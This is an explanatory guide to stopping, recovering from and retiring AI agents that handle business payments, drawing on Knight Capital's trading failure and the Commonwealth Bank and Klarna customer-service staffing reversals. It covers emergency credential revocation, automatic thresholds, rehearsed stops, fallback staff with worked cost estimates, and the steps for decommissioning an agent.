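Refusing new tasks suits a planned update, when the agent is working properly and can finish what it has started. It is too slow when a fault is causing the agent to send money to the wrong people.

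If the agent is interrupted after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same supplier again when it restarts. Staff should compare the agent's unfinished tasks with the bank's list of payments before restarting it.

Revoking credentials is the best emergency stop because it does not depend on the agent responding to a command. It must cover every credential the agent can use, including any it has passed to another agent. Some systems keep accepting a token until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account that obtained it, so the owner needs to find out beforehand whether the company's finance system does this.

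None of these three ways of stopping the system repairs the damage already done. If Knight had disconnected its router after five minutes, it would still have owned shares it did not want. The agent should not repair the damage itself, because whatever caused the fault may still be there.

### What nobody can take back

A company can restore a deleted record if its staff can find a usable backup, which PocketOS could not do when it needed to. A payment is harder to reverse because the recipient may have spent the money or may refuse the bank's request to return it. The company may then have to pay the right supplier at once, bear the loss and try to recover the money separately.

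Once someone has read a message, a correction may arrive too late. A customer told that a refund is available may already have bought the ticket, as Jake Moffatt had. The company should then correct the answer, find everyone else who received it and decide whether to honour it. It can find those people only if the audit trail shows who received the answer.

Disclosures of data are the hardest actions to reverse. If the agent emails one supplier's bank details to another, the company can ask the recipient to delete the email but can't check for copies. It can also warn the affected supplier to watch for fraud. That supplier can change its account number, but some leaked data, such as an employee's date of birth, can't be changed.

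Some effects also reach people who never dealt with the company. On the morning of Knight's failure, 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of their volume. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. Restoring Knight's software could not reverse those trades.

A delay before an action takes effect makes many mistakes reversible. If the finance system holds each payment for an hour and staff stop the agent 40 minutes after a fault begins, they can cancel every bad payment before it leaves. Delay does not suit a live conversation with a customer, and an urgent payment may need a person to release it early. Suppliers often expect to wait weeks for payment of ordinary invoices, so an extra hour makes almost no difference.

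### Two companies that needed their staff

When an agent stops, its work still has to be done. Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Swedish payments company Klarna both changed their minds about how many customer service staff they needed alongside AI. Both companies kept using AI in customer service, though news reports often describe these cases as failed AI projects.

Commonwealth Bank introduced a voice bot on its enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot, as American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's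 *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

Even if that figure was right, it was weak support for the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day, which would not fill a job unless the calls were very long. The bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day, according to TelcoNews Australia. The claimed reduction was therefore less than 1% of the total, so small that an ordinary busy week could hide it.

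The Finance Sector Union called the bank's claim "an outright lie". According to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were rising, and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, saying the bank would not be open about call volumes.

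In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts and apologised. It told iTnews that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). Staff could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The Nightly, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded calls had risen.

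The bank and the union may both have been right about the numbers. The bot could have handled 2,000 calls a week while total calls rose for some other reason. Managers would then have misjudged how many people they needed, even though they were right about the bot.

The bank and the union both describe employees keeping jobs they had not yet lost, and neither blames the extra calls on the bot. Later accounts were more dramatic. *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) reported that customers had flooded the bank with unresolved issues and that it was "rehiring staff". None of these accounts reports that the bank withdrew the bot. In July 2026, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that the bank was extending an AI agent that connects customers to support. The bank planned its workforce badly, but there is no sign that it had lost control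 of the software.

Klarna's reversal is harder to classify. In February 2024 the company said its assistant, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". He promised customers would always be able to reach a person.

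Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the hiring began with a pilot of two freelance workers, and that a spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Klarna had never relied on the assistant alone. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, it still outsourced work to a "few thousand human agents", whom Siemiatkowski hoped eventually to replace with the new remote workers.

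Employees told Business Insider that by September 2025 Klarna was also moving people from marketing, engineering and legal teams into customer service, though Fisher, who relays their account, notes that the number is unclear. Yet in November Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Those are the company's own figures, but they show that Klarna had not abandoned the assistant.

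Bad staffing decisions do not fully explain the quality problems at Klarna, which also depended partly on how well the assistant performed. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. One test is weak evidence, but it suggests that the assistant was of limited use rather than out of control. Better permissions or a faster stop would not have made it more helpful, though more people to take over the conversations it could not handle might have.

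Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision within weeks because the 45 employees were still there. Klarna, which had stopped hiring for over a year, had to recruit and retrain people. Many other employers also seem to have had to hire again. The recruitment firm Robert Half found that just under a third of US and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one, according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). The most common reasons included AI needing more human oversight and quality control than expected. However, Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and about two-thirds of those managers had not rehired.

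### Making the stop automatic

The automatic halt that Gartner recommends for agents that act alone depends on well-chosen thresholds. For an invoice agent that prepares about 40 payments a day, the owner might set these:

- more than 80 payments in a day
- more payments than invoices received
- a daily total above twice the usual amount
- five failed or refused actions within ten minutes

Comparing payments with invoices would catch a fault like Knight's. The SEC criticised the firm for not comparing the orders that entered its router with those that left it. With 212 orders entering and several million leaving, the difference would have been obvious.

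Crossing a threshold should automatically disable the agent's credentials. Knight's $2 million limit was useless because it relied on a person to know the limit, notice the breach and decide what to do. The program that checks the thresholds should run separately from the agent and halt the agent if the program's data arrives late.

The owner can test the thresholds on past records before using them. If the company prepared more than 80 payments on six days last year, all at month-end, the first threshold would cause about six false alarms a year. The owner can accept them or set a higher limit for those days. Raising the limit year-round would also remove the false alarms, but it would let a fault run longer on other days.

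### Who stops it, and how fast

Thresholds will miss some faults, such as payments that are normal in number and size but go to the wrong supplier, so the owner or the deputy must be able to stop the agent whenever it is running. They need a phone that receives the alerts and a login that works from home. The agent should not run when neither of them is available, which may rule out Sundays.

The person on duty should be able to stop the agent without knowing what is wrong. Knight's staff tried to find the cause first, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute. If someone were reprimanded for one unnecessary stop, everyone on the rota would learn to wait for proof. But before restarting the agent or going back to an older version, the owner should understand the fault and test the repair.

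Rehearsing a stop shows whether it works and how long it takes. Suppose a colleague starts a harmless fault in the test copy of the finance system at six on a Friday evening, without warning the person on duty. The alert takes 12 minutes to reach that person, who needs eight minutes to get to a computer and sign in, and one more to disable the agent's account. The finance system keeps accepting the agent's existing token for another 19 minutes. The stop has taken 40 minutes, and at two payments a minute the agent could have sent 80 bad ones.

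Cancelling the token along with the account would cut the time needed to stop the agent to 21 minutes, and sending alerts by phone instead of email might cut it to about ten. Without the rehearsal, the company might have believed that it could stop the agent in one minute, the time it takes to disable the account. A shorter test on the live system, at a quiet time, can confirm that the real credentials behave like those in the test copy.

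Rehearsals can cause accidents too. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One trading desk mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its list and changed how that system worked, but it did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders, and ten months later its router sent them. A rehearsal should therefore end only when a second person confirms that everything is back to normal, and any problem it reveals should prompt a check of similar systems.

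If nobody can say when the stop was last rehearsed and how long it took, the owner should assume that the stop doesn't work.

### How long to keep people ready

After the system is stopped, staff need working logins, enough time and the knowledge to do the work by hand. Time may be the scarcest of these, since companies in the Sinch survey reported extra support work after rollbacks. Processing 800 invoices a month by hand, at 12 minutes each, takes 160 hours, roughly one person's full-time work. If the people named in the fallback plan have left or taken other full-time jobs, the plan will fail on the first day.

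Before launch, the company should set a date until which it will keep the manual route staffed. Commonwealth Bank was reviewing jobs within about two months of introducing its bot, too soon to see how call volumes changed over a year. An invoice team might stay in place until the agent has been through a year-end. If the agent has a serious fault in the three months before the set date, the company should postpone it. Staff should also process some real invoices by hand each month, because people forget procedures they don't use.

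Spare staff and false alarms both cost money, and a simple calculation can show when they are worth it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Klarna said its assistant saved $39 million in 2024 by doing the work of more than 800 full-time employees, according to The Information. That puts the cost of staff at a little under $49,000 per employee.

Suppose an invoice agent has one serious fault every two years, which sends $1,000 a minute to the wrong accounts, and the company recovers none of it. If nobody notices for three hours, the company loses $180,000. An automatic halt that stops the agent after five minutes would reduce the loss to $5,000. That saves $175,000 per fault, or an expected $87,500 a year. If the halt also causes two false alarms a month, each costing $300 in staff time and delay, those cost $7,200 a year.

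After a real fault, the agent stays off for three weeks, or 15 working days. Without a trained clerk, the company loses $4,000 a day in late fees and missed discounts, for a total of $60,000. With a clerk ready to take over, it loses only the first day's $4,000, so the clerk saves $56,000 per fault. In the first year, when the agent is new, the company might expect two serious faults instead of one every two years.

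| Precaution | Cost per year | Expected loss it prevents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt, after the first year | $7,200 | $87,500 |
| Full-time spare clerk, first year | $49,000 | $112,000 |
| Full-time spare clerk, later years | $49,000 | $28,000 |
| Clerk who practises one day a week, later years | $9,800 | $28,000 |

The halt is easily worth its false alarms. It would break even at about 290 a year, but staff would start ignoring the alarms or find a way to switch them off long before there were that many. The full-time clerk is worth paying for only in the first year. After that, it would be better to have a clerk who does other work four days a week, processes invoices on the fifth, and can move to invoices full-time if the agent stops.

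These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the fault rate. A full-time clerk pays off only if the company expects at least one serious fault about every 14 months. A small firm with $100,000 in the bank should also care more about a possible $180,000 loss than about its average yearly cost, because it could not survive that loss.

### Retiring an agent

An agent that nobody uses can still do harm if parts of it remain. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years when Knight's update activated it. If Knight had deleted the code in 2003, the flag could not have activated it.

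The owner should first stop new tasks, hand unfinished ones to a named person and check whether any other system depends on the agent's results. The owner then has to remove four things.

| What to remove | Where it may survive | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Scripts, another agent's settings or the vendor's platform | Try the old login and tokens, and confirm that every system refuses them |
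| Scheduled jobs | A month-end or yearly task that starts the agent again | Read the full schedule, since a yearly job may not run for months |
| Stored memory | Notes about suppliers, search indexes and the vendor's copies | Search for a supplier the agent dealt with, and get the vendor's written confirmation of deletion |
| Code | A server that someone missed, or a setting that can still call the old function | Compare every server with a complete list |

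An agent's memory is easy to overlook because older bots usually had none. An agent may have saved a correct note in March that a supplier "prefers the new account number", but by September the supplier has changed accounts again. If the company's next agent inherits the note, it may send money to the old account. Such notes can also contain personal data that the company no longer has a reason to keep.

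The company should keep the retired agent's audit trail, instructions and version numbers. It can store them in an archive where no program can run the instructions and the agent's old account has no access.

A second person should then check the removal. At Knight, the technician who missed the eighth server had no reason to think anything was wrong, and a colleague with a list of the eight servers could have found the mistake in minutes. The check should also cover people's access, since custodians of the General Services Administration's retired bots kept their access for months.

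The checker should look again after the next month-end, this time at the login records of each system the agent used. If the old account has signed in since the retirement date, the checker should disable it at once and then find out who or what was using it. The logins may come from a forgotten report that the finance team still needs, or from someone using stolen credentials.
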